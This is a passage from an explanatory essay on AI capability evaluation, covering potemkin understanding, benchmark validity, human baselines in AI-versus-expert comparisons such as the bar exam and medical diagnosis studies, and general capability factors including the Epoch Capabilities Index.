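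To find out how common this is, the researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. They used a definition as the keystone, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands haikus. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. They then had to use the concepts they had defined by classifying examples, writing new ones under constraints, and editing text so that it did or did not fit the concept.

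The models' reported error rate was higher for classification (0.55) than for writing examples or editing (0.40 each), but they got a smaller share of the classifications wrong, about 28% compared with about 40% for the other two tasks. Guessing gets half of the classification questions right, so the researchers doubled that error rate to make 1 equal to chance.

In another test, each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then classified its own text in a separate query. Inconsistency averaged 0.22 on a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is chance, so the two answers conflicted about 11% of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03.

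The researchers also built an automatic test from MMLU. When a model answered a question correctly, they had it write related questions, answer them and grade the answers. They also had it write slightly wrong answers, to check that it was not approving everything. The average error rate was 0.62 on the same kind of scale, or about 31% wrong grades. The paper calls this a lower bound on potemkin understanding, because a model may fail to notice its own mistakes. Although o3-mini was the more consistent model, it did worse here than GPT-4o, at 0.66 against 0.46.

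Calling these figures a lower bound assumes that every wrong grade reveals a misunderstanding. In one of the paper's examples, a model correctly worked out that two people are third cousins if the grandfather of one's father and the grandfather of the other's mother were brothers, but its grade contradicted this. Many people who know what a third cousin is would make the same kind of mistake.

*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions and pass exams without understanding much, and points out that the study had no human baseline. The post halves all three error rates in the main experiment, although the researchers had doubled only the one for classification. Mancoridis and colleagues do give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make. They also tried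 larger keystones, which required correct classifications as well as a definition, but the models' later answers were only slightly more reliable.

The objection about students is right, but the argument can still hold. An exam can be useful even if some people pass without understanding the subject, as 10% did in the invented example. The argument depends on whether models do so much more often, and the study has no human baseline, so we can't use it to estimate the difference. The models it tested also date from 2024 and early 2025, so we shouldn't apply its error rates to current systems.

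### Should AI systems take human tests at all?

Sühr and colleagues think that researchers should stop using human tests to attribute human traits to AI. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead. Test designers choose and score their questions using a particular group of people, and the scores may not mean the same thing outside that group. They also warn that testing language models on the bar exam attracts wide media attention and encourages misplaced trust in the models.

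Roschelle's *Stop Judging AI Using Human Exams* explains how exam questions are selected. Designers try out many questions on a sample of students and keep those that separate stronger students from weaker ones. They then check whether scores on the finished exam agree with other measures of the students' performance. Each step uses data from people only. Roschelle compares language models to a house painter he once met on a flight, who had learned a great deal of physics from encyclopedias. The painter was an excellent conversationalist, but nobody would have mistaken him for a university physicist.

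Part of this problem has a practical solution. *Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* proposes applying the methods of human testing to AI data. It uses models' answers to GSM8K and medical exam questions to estimate how hard each question is for models, how well it separates strong models from weak ones, and how easily a model could guess the answer. This answers Roschelle's complaint about how designers select questions, but it does not establish what the selected questions measure. A question may separate models because the better ones know more law, or only because they are larger and had more training.

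Many AI benchmark papers give no evidence that their benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of this property, called construct validity. While 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure, nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 38.2% of the benchmarks took questions from human exams or other existing sources, and 27.0% relied at least partly on easily available data. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covers papers from leading academic conferences up to 2024, so it may miss better or worse practice at AI companies.

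Sühr and colleagues want new tests built for AI, but they admit that nobody has settled whether one model counts as an individual or a population, or what a representative sample of models would be. Models also change so quickly that a population may be out of date by the time researchers have defined it. And an employer who wants to know whether an AI can do a human job, such as advising clients, may find good evidence about the quality of its advice more useful than a new theory of machine traits.

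### Networks of related measures

Freiesleben proposes building up such evidence with an approach from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. They argued in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, a set of expected relationships between the construct, other constructs and things researchers can observe. A test is valid to the extent that its scores show those relationships.

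For reasoning, researchers would first write down the network. They might propose that reasoning consists of tasks such as continuing number sequences and solving logical puzzles, that it should rise with working memory, and that it should be largely independent of emotional intelligence. They would then design a benchmark for each task and check that it agrees with other benchmarks for the same task. Next, they would combine the tasks into a reasoning score and check whether it is related to the other abilities as expected. If it isn't, they would have to revise either the benchmarks or the network.

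Scores should also predict the outcomes people use them to forecast, a requirement psychologists call criterion validity. Freiesleben gives the example of someone who chooses a model to fill in tax forms because it has a high reasoning score. That choice makes sense only if models with higher reasoning scores are better at filling in tax forms.

Freiesleben accepts the objection that such a network comes from research on people, but thinks it is a good place to start, because readers will understand a word like "reasoning" in its human sense whatever researchers intend. Some studies suggest that models can have very high reasoning scores and very low working memory. This could mean that the benchmarks are bad or that the human theory does not fit the models. Freiesleben would suspect the benchmarks first, since AI researchers have only recently begun to validate them carefully. But if better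 benchmarks gave the same result, we would have learned that inferring memory from reasoning, which is fairly safe for people, is unsafe for these models.

Testing a model on hundreds of tasks is much easier than testing a person on them, so researchers could build richer networks for AI than psychologists have for people. But the benchmarks might all share the same fault. Sühr and colleagues point out that when several supposed tests of intelligence agree, they may all be measuring the size of the models and the amount of training. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* found that abilities extracted from benchmark scores often just reflected model size. A network that includes only benchmarks can't rule this out, so it also needs results from real work.

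### What a score can still establish

Even without a theory of what a benchmark measures, a score can support the conclusion that a model will do about as well on new questions of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give sufficient conditions for expecting this: the test questions are independent of the model, which rules out training on them; they are sampled independently from the same source as the new questions; and there are enough of them. Mancoridis and colleagues also accept that a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another sample. Any broader conclusion, such as one about legal competence, needs further assumptions and evidence for them.

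Benchmarks can also rank models reliably. When researchers recreated the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed but their order stayed much the same. Sühr and colleagues accept that this makes benchmarks useful for tracking progress, but add that the rankings are stable only among models with the same training data. That is a reason not to expect a model's ranking against people on one task to hold on another.

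An exam can still be useful even if an AI could pass it without being able to advise clients. A model that passes can read a legal question and produce acceptable answers, which no chess program could do. With the invented numbers, an AI that failed would have only about a 10% chance of being able to advise clients, down from 30%. In this example, a failure changes our estimate far more than a pass does, provided the failure wasn't due to something trivial such as the answer format.

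New, unpublished problems make a pass more informative, because the model cannot have memorised the answers. CritPt, for example, consists of 71 unpublished physics problems at doctoral level. According to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, the best result at the time was 11.6%, by GPT-5.2, even though leading models had already neared the maximum on older knowledge tests. Developers have released much stronger models since, so the figure does not show what AI can do now.

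Suppose a new bar exam cut the chance that an AI unable to advise clients would pass from 80% to 30%, while an AI able to advise them had a 90% chance. A pass would then raise the probability that the AI can advise clients from 30% to about 56%. Some of the remaining doubt would come from parts of the job that no written exam covers. Examiners could test one of these parts with simulated clients who mention an important fact only if the AI asks the right question. If an AI without the ability had only a 10% chance of passing both the exam and the interviews, and an AI with it still had a 90% chance, passing both would raise the probability to about 79%, the same as for the person.

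## What makes a comparison between an AI and human experts fair?

When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score in about the top 10% of test takers. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) reports that this figure seems to be based on February sittings of the exam in Illinois, when many candidates are retaking it after failing in July. Compared with July test takers, GPT-4 scored below the 69th percentile. Martínez estimated that it scored at about the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates and the 48th among those who passed. On the essays alone, it scored at about the 15th percentile among those who passed.

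GPT-4's score was 298 out of 400 throughout, enough to pass in every state that used the exam, and only the comparison group changed. For a client choosing between the model and a lawyer, the relevant group is the people who passed, since nobody else may practise. GPT-4 is long out of date, but a percentile still means little unless we know which group was used for comparison.

### The people behind the baseline

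*Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations* (Wei et al., 2025) reviews 115 human baselines. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026), such reviews have found that researchers often tested a small number of people who were easy to recruit, gave them different questions than they gave the model, and did not report how uncertain the human score was.

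How much people practise a task can affect the comparison as much as how they are recruited. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2015) compared two people with an image-recognition program called GoogLeNet. For each photograph, they could make five guesses from a list of 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. The first person practised on 500 images and beat the program, with an error rate of 5.1% against 6.8% on the same test images. The second practised on only 100 and lost, with 12.0% against 5.8%. In February 2015, Microsoft researchers announced that a new program had surpassed human-level performance with an error rate of 4.94%. They were comparing it with the first person's 5.1%.

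### Performance and competence

The second person could presumably have learned to tell the dogs apart. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied an old distinction from linguistics to cases like this. Competence is what a person or system knows or can do, and performance is what it does on a given occasion. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar. When a machine fails where people succeed, or the other way round, the two may differ in competence, or some constraint may have kept one of them from showing it.

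In one of Firestone's examples, an image-recognition program confidently labels images that look like static to people as, say, a particular animal. The program had to choose from a fixed list of labels, while people were free to call the images static. This difference in instructions made the gap between people and the program look wider than it was. When Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou gave people some of the labels and asked which one the program had chosen, people usually picked the right one.

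Andrew Lampinen found the opposite mistake in research on nested grammar. In the sentence "The keys that the man near the doors holds are heavy", the reader has to match "holds" with "man" and "are" with "keys". Earlier work had concluded that language models handled such sentences less reliably than people. But the people had received instructions and training, while the models had received only the text to continue. In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2022), Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with much less guidance than the people had received, and the models did better than the people. His reanalysis of the human data also suggested that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first. The earlier results were weak evidence about the models' grammar because the models had not been shown what the task was.

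Developmental psychologists call such extra difficulties task demands. A child may understand what someone else believes but fail a test of it because the question is too long to follow. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) tested this idea on AI. A researcher can ask a model which of two sentences is grammatical, or check which one the model assigns a higher probability. The first method also requires the model to understand a question about grammar, and models did worse on it. The gap was largest for models that were small or had little training data, so this problem may affect today's leading systems less.

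A test can also overstate competence. Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who tapped out the answers to sums with a hoof. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 keynote lecture, Melanie Mitchell recounts how a German commission declared his abilities genuine in 1904. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if he couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been reading people's expressions to know when to stop tapping. Pfungst discovered this by changing the test conditions; more sums of the same kind would never have revealed it.

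A comparison can be fairer when the AI and the humans work under different conditions. In a benchmark called ARC, solvers must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. People see the colours, while the successful AI systems had read each grid as rows of numbers. This translation seems reasonable in a test of abstract reasoning, much as an examiner might read the questions aloud to a blind candidate, but it removes part of the task in a test of visual reasoning. Mitchell and her colleagues also asked solvers of a simpler version to state the rule. When people produced the correct grid, they gave the intended rule about 90% of the time. The models tested, which included OpenAI's o3, did so about 70% of the time, so some of their correct answers came from a different rule.

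The philosopher Cameron Buckner warns against a further bias, which he calls anthropofabulation, of judging other minds by an exaggerated picture of our own. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* he applies the warning to AI. People sometimes contradict themselves, are swayed by irrelevant details or can't explain how they reached an answer, so these faults alone don't show that a model lacks some human ability. Only a test of people under similar conditions can show whether the model has these faults more often than they do.

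What counts as fair also depends on the purpose of the comparison. Researchers testing whether a model has an ability that people have should give both sides equivalent instructions and remove irrelevant obstacles. If they want to know which would do a job better, they should let both work as they normally would, with the tools and colleagues available to them. A result from one kind of comparison can be badly misleading when used to answer the other question.

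### Doctors and an AI on simulated cases

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that diagnoses patients step by step. Reuters reported that it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases (*Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026). The Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) said it was right on 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians without reference materials were right 22% of the time, and those who could use textbooks and web searches were right 36% of the time.

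*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the procedure. The AI or physician first reads two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 52-year-old man in a hospital in Argentina with a fever and failing lungs. They can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file answers the questions and supplies the test results, inventing plausible ones for tests the real patient never had. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and accepts it if the difference would leave the patient's care largely unchanged.

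The conditions in that version were as follows:

| | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the diagnosis | One language model playing five doctors with different roles | 21 generalists from the US and UK, with a median of 12 years' experience |
| Cases | All 304 | An average of 36 each, from the 56 most recent |
| Outside help | A simulated panel that debated each step | No search engines, AI tools or other online medical sources |
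| Time | A series of automated rounds | No limit, but an average of 11.8 minutes per case |
| Average cost of visits and tests | $2,396 in one setting, $7,184 in the most accurate | $2,963 |
| Correct diagnoses | 79.9% and 85.5% in those settings | 19.9% |

Some of these differences favoured the AI. In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected that the study had deprived physicians of textbooks, colleagues and other resources they rely on, and that 21 generalists were too few to support broad conclusions. Nori and colleagues had banned searching because the cases are online and physicians might have found the answers. They also asked the physicians to complete as many cases as possible, which may have encouraged them to hurry.

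Other differences mattered less than they might seem to. The AI was scored on more cases than the physicians, but this didn't help it, because it generally did better on the 56 recent cases than on the full set. It also didn't win only by ordering more tests, since in its cheaper setting it spent less per case than the physicians. The AI outscored even the best physician, who reached 41%.

If the two groups of physicians were otherwise alike, we can estimate from the later figures that references raised their accuracy by 14 percentage points and reduced the AI's lead from 61 points to 47. Carvalho and colleagues were right that the ban on references had made the physicians look worse, but most of the gap remained without the ban.

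The choice of generalists is harder to correct. 박 cites the news site TechCrunch as pointing out that specialists or teams normally handle cases this difficult. Nori and colleagues raise the same issue, asking whether a system with such broad knowledge should be compared with one doctor or with something like a whole hospital. The answer would depend on where the system will be used. The comparison is fair for a remote clinic that has only a generalist, but less fair for a large hospital that could call in a specialist.

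None of the patients in the journal's cases was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease that wasn't there. The published study added cases from US emergency admissions, which are more ordinary. On those, 박 reports 80% for the AI and 47% for physicians. The AI's advantage is therefore less likely to be confined to rare diseases, although hospitalized patients are still sicker than most people who see a doctor.

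### When the experts' answers are wrong

In its study, Microsoft graded both the AI and the physicians against diagnoses that hospital teams had reached with far more information than either had at the start. The answer key was therefore probably much more reliable than the physicians. In other fields, the answer key is only as reliable as the experts who wrote it.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from specialists. Most adapt a known calculation to a new case, and each has an answer that is hard to guess. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could search the web, write code and work for up to eight hours on most problems. It solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of less than $3 each. Without web search it solved 46, which suggests that it had memorised much of the research literature.

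No group of physicists took the same test as the AI, but Chandra and colleagues estimate that a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less without AI. For one problem, a team member took about a day to adapt calculations from his own earlier paper, and the team thinks other experts would have needed several days. Each contributor worked in their own speciality, while the AI had to attempt all 50 problems, which no single physicist could do. Some contributors had used AI to help solve their problems. The team also ran the full test only once per system, so the exact scores are uncertain.

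At first, Astra seemed to have made several more mistakes. When the team went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. In every such case, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) reports something similar. Before testing a system on the theory problems from the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, the researchers had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro review the problems and official solutions. It found a few errors, which the researchers confirmed and had not seen anyone point out publicly.

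Errors like these limit how high an accurate system can score. Suppose that 90% of the answers in a key are right, and that two wrong answers almost never match by chance. A system that solves every problem then scores 90%, while a system that makes exactly the same mistakes as the experts scores 100%, even though it is worse. More generally, if a system is right with probability *s*, the key is right with probability *k*, and their errors are unrelated, the system's expected score is about *s* × *k*. Mistakes in the key hardly matter while *s* is low, because the system's own errors cause most of the lost marks, but once *s* is higher than *k*, the experts' errors cause most of them.

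The physicists could correct their key because anyone with the right training can redo a disputed calculation. But checking only the answers that a strong system disputes will miss any mistakes it shares with the experts. And in many fields there is no calculation to redo. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, imagines an AI that detects a cancer on a scan where no doctor can see one. The detection counts as an error if it is scored against the doctors' labels. Someone could check a year later which patients had developed cancer and find that the AI was right, but Manheim doubts that anyone would. If the AI recommended a better treatment that doctors considered unsafe, they would reject it, and there might never be an outcome to check.

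Chandra and colleagues conclude that some models may already surpass the best human researchers at concrete calculations. They do not extend this to physics research as a whole, where someone first has to build a theory and find a question worth calculating. In their experience, current systems are poor at choosing problems and slow to switch to an easier one when they get stuck, though they acknowledge they can't quantify this.

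### Contests without a human judge

Chess programs passed the best human players years ago, but we can still measure their progress by having them play each other, because the rules of chess determine who won. If grandmasters had graded the programs' moves instead, the grades would have stopped being useful around the time of Deep Blue, as Manheim points out, because a grandmaster may mark down a winning move.

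Chess ratings turn the results into a scale. A player rated *D* points above an opponent should score, on average, 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91, or 91%. Suppose program A is 400 points above the world champion, and program B is 400 points above A. The champion would score about 9% against A and 1% against B, and after a few games might be unable to tell which was stronger. B would score about 91% against A, which would make the difference in strength obvious. Adding stronger programs extends the scale as far as needed, and no human has to understand the moves.

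This works because a checkmate doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If two AI systems compete to write the better legal advice and a lawyer picks the winner, the contest has the same weakness as an answer key written by that lawyer. Formal proofs also avoid this problem because a computer can check each step, even if no human could have found the proof.

### A scale instead of a single expert

"Expert level" is a poor unit of measurement even below the top of the human range. In the bar exam dispute, the same score ranked near the top of one group of test-takers and in the middle of another. Romero and colleagues propose measuring AI against the whole distribution of human ability, with separate scales for 18 kinds of demand, such as reasoning, comprehension and knowledge.

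The level of a question on their scale depends on the proportion *p* of the world's population that could answer it:

L = −log_B(p)

If the base *B* is 10, a question that everyone can answer is at level 0, one that a tenth of people can answer is at level 1, and one that a thousandth can answer is at level 3. A system's level on each scale then indicates how rare its ability is among people. Romero and colleagues estimate a separate base for each kind of demand so that a given level means the same thing on every scale. They find that current AI is stronger relative to people in knowledge than in the other dimensions, which a single comparison with experts would not show.

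Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so *p* has to be an estimate. Romero and colleagues start from real test results, including international school assessments, and have a language model predict how the world's population would have done, given what is known about the people tested. They checked the method by predicting a full sample's results from a subgroup's, and the best versions had low errors. That is encouraging, but going from a sample of schoolchildren to all of humanity is a much bigger extrapolation.

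The scale also assumes that questions few people can answer tend to be hard for AI. Romero and colleagues defend this assumption by citing evidence that people and AI systems tend to fail on the same questions, provided researchers choose a good measure of difficulty. If an AI system finds different questions hard than people do, a single level would describe it badly.

For some decisions, the world's population is the wrong reference group. A patient choosing between an AI and a doctor gains little from learning that the AI knows more medicine than 99.9% of people, because the doctor does too. Knowing where the AI ranks among doctors working under their usual conditions would be more useful. No human reference group is enough for problems that nobody can solve. For those problems, *p* is zero and the formula gives no finite level, so ranking systems still requires contests, checkable proofs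 or outcomes that arrive later.

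## Do the abilities of AI systems rise and fall together?

When people infer that an AI system can advise clients because it passed the bar exam, they usually rely on how abilities go together in humans. Researchers can also check how abilities go together in AI by giving many models the same tests and seeing whether the models that do well on one also do well on the others. They usually do well on most of them, and this is the best general evidence for inferring one AI ability from another.

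### General ability in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. He proposed that a single ability explained this and called it *g*, for general intelligence.

A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. One way to look for it is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation between test-takers as possible. Statisticians call this sum the first component. Suppose there are *n* tests, all on the same scale, and every pair has the same correlation *r*. The first component then captures this share of the variation:

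(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.5, the first principal component captures 55% of the variance in scores. If the tests were unrelated, it would capture only 10%, the share of a single test. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) puts the usual figure for people at 40–60%.

In people, *g* also helps predict educational attainment and job performance, and independently built sets of tests give nearly the same *g*. Psychologists still disagree about its cause. Spearman suggested that it was a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that each test might draw on many small abilities, with enough overlap between tests to make the scores correlate. Others think that abilities strengthen one another as a child develops. All these theories predict positive correlations, so the correlations alone can't show that people have one underlying ability.

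### Models in place of people

For AI, researchers treat models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac did this in 2024 with 591 models and 12 tests, and Krakauer reports that the general factor they found accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores.

The newest large study, *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026), uses scores that the testing company Artificial Analysis had published by July 2026. In that data, 96 configurations (each one model at one reasoning setting) had results on all 12 benchmarks, which ranged from graduate-level science questions to tasks modelled on paid professional work. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. For 12 tests with that correlation, the formula above gives 81% of the variance for the first component, and the measured share was 79.4%.

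The correlations also hold across subjects. The research organisation Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

AI scores may correlate so strongly partly because the models differ so much in age. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Newer models likewise beat older ones at nearly everything, so two abilities can rise together without either helping the other. Three studies therefore adjusted for release date or for model size, which is the number of internal connection strengths that training sets:

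| Study | Models and tests | What it measured | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | First component's share of all variation | 90% | 77% (release date) |
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | First factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common | 74.5% | 59.6% (release date) |
| *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* | 4,395 models, 19 sets of questions | Average correlation between tests | 0.64 | 0.48 (model size) |

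The links between abilities got weaker in all three but did not disappear. Zhu's estimate is very uncertain, since the 95% interval for the change runs from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33. If scores follow bell curves, the correlation of 0.64 in the last row means that the better of two models on one test is also the better on another about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At the row's other correlation, 0.48, which is closer to a comparison between models of the same size, the figure is about 67%.

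The thesis in that last row, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor is mostly a proxy for model size. In a conventional analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared. In an analysis that let size influence several abilities separately, the three main factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. But the split was almost the same in an analysis that left size out and only transformed the scores to allow for guessing and for the limits at 0% and 100%. The transformation therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and the control for size added little. Size also explained only about 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

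The correlations probably have other causes. Krakauer points out that developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text and aim for high scores on the same well-known benchmarks. The correlations are still useful, because a new model trained on the usual data with the usual aims will probably fit the pattern. But a developer could make a small model that is excellent at one subject and poor at the rest, and anyone who inferred its other abilities from its performance in that subject would be badly wrong.

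### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one dimension captures so much, researchers might give each model a single number. One obstacle is that old and new models have rarely been tested on the same benchmarks, because a benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It links the benchmarks through models that were tested on several of them, much as examiners can compare two classes that took different exams if some students took both.

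Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates as new results arrive. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model *m* should get on a benchmark *b*:

performance(m, b) = σ(α_b[C_m − D_b]) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b[C_m − D_b]))

C_m is the model's capability (its ECI). D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α_b sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

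Even on a one-dimensional scale, which of two tests is harder may depend on the model taking them. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21 respectively, so scores rise faster with ECI on ARC-AGI. For a model with an ECI of 140, the formula gives expected scores of about 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. For a model with an ECI of 150, it gives about 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

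A computer searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores together, without using release dates or model size. The formula depends only on differences, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (*The Epoch Brief*, November 2026) reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. With the ARC-AGI values above, a model at 174 should score 99.8% and one at 164 98%, so only harder benchmarks can separate them reliably.

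Ho and colleagues chose a single number to describe each model's capability for simplicity, and they acknowledge that it can't fully describe what a model can do. Their formula still explained an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. METR had measured the length of software tasks that models could complete, and the capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that length, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. A broad index should therefore usually predict a model's performance on a new kind of test better than any one score.

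### What one number leaves out

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for further dimensions in the data behind the index. The first component captured about half of the variation, less than in the studies above. The second was only borderline statistically significant. It gave positive weights to benchmarks on which models act as agents, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative weights to a video benchmark (−0.35) and very hard mathematics (−0.26). The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

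A similar difference showed up in much newer models. To compare models within a subject, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope but re-estimates the models' capability from that subject's benchmarks alone. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports a general index of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. In software engineering, however, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. A company that chose a programming assistant by the general index would have picked the model with the lower software engineering score.

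Krakauer found signs of specialisation in a different way, by removing the general factor from five benchmarks and examining the correlations that remained. Seven of the ten pairs were then negatively correlated, but removing a component that weights five tests almost equally forces the average remaining correlation to be roughly −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The negative correlations are therefore little evidence that developers trade one ability against another. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative, such as those between competition mathematics and graduate-level science (0.59) and between school arithmetic and short programming tasks (0.53).

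*BenchScope* (2026) compared the components found in different subsets of models and found that only the first two were reproducible. Later components depended on which models the researchers included. A claim that AI has, say, eight distinct abilities may therefore hold only for the models studied.

Epoch AI describes two explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on agents and coding did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Stronger evidence would come from training a model on one ability and measuring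 what happens to the others. Buyers can rely on the correlation in either world, but forecasters who expect it to last are assuming that, if the contingent explanation is right, developers will keep paying to improve every ability.

### Human experts on the same scale

An ECI of 150 means little to someone who has never used GPT-5. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, tried to make the scale easier to interpret by adding people to it. It took human scores from published studies, sorted them into groups such as "Skilled Generalist" and "Domain Expert", and treated each group as another model. On Ho and colleagues' original scale, average humans scored 0.55, skilled generalists 1.54, domain experts 2.54 and top performers 4.53. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored 2.54, and GPT-5 scored 2.81.

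These results exclude 8 of the 38 benchmarks. When the Lab included all 38, average humans scored above both domain experts and skilled generalists. This happened because of how the method measures difficulty. As Epoch AI notes, the index reflects how hard tasks are for AI models on average, not for people. Most of the scores for average humans came from common-sense and visual tests on which models had done poorly, including one on which three volunteers got everything right. The formula counts success on those tests as evidence of great capability. Skilled generalists had mostly taken difficult science tests, and got only 22% on one of them.

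Missing data made this worse. Most groups had only two to four scores, and when the Lab filled some gaps with estimates, most of the expert groups moved back above average humans. The groups also combine different people. The "Top Performer" is a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad on one benchmark and the best player of a geography game on another, and probably nobody is both. The Lab's scale is a reasonable summary of technical and scientific test results, but it depends on leaving out the tests where people and models differ most.

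People and models can find different parts of the same task hard. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used a game in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain one. The 11 human players had trouble remembering. They averaged 0.878 out of 1 from memory on the hard version with pictures, but about 0.98 across all versions when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had that record but had trouble using the information in front of them. Several scored close to zero on the hard version with pictures, and GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the researchers added a written description to the picture.

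The same paper also found a general factor in the results of 156 models on ten benchmarks. A general factor means that models tend to rank in the same order from one test to the next, which can happen even if all of them do badly on a task that humans find easy.

### What is a point worth?

According to Epoch AI, the index's values mean nothing by themselves, but a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI adds that other things people care about need not rise in step with the index.

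Task length is a good example. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain came with roughly a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete. Suppose that relationship holds and a model at 140 can complete one-hour tasks. A model at 150 could then complete four-hour tasks, and one at 160 sixteen-hour tasks. Both steps are ten points, but the first adds three hours and the second adds twelve. Neither points nor hours are the true unit of ability. An employer who needs four-hour tasks done gains a great deal from the first step and perhaps nothing from the second.

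The size of a point also depends on the S-shaped curve that the formula assumes. A different curve could change the gaps between models without changing their order, so the order is more trustworthy than any claim that one model is twice as far ahead as another.

### From a high score to a new task

To test how well general performance predicts results on a particular benchmark, Zhu left out each of four benchmarks of professional or agentic work in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation between models. Using three factors raised this to 81%, although the advantage disappeared with some prediction methods that fitted the data less well. The typical error for the simple average was 0.47 standard deviations, which would be about 9 percentage points on a benchmark where models' scores had a standard deviation of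 20 points.

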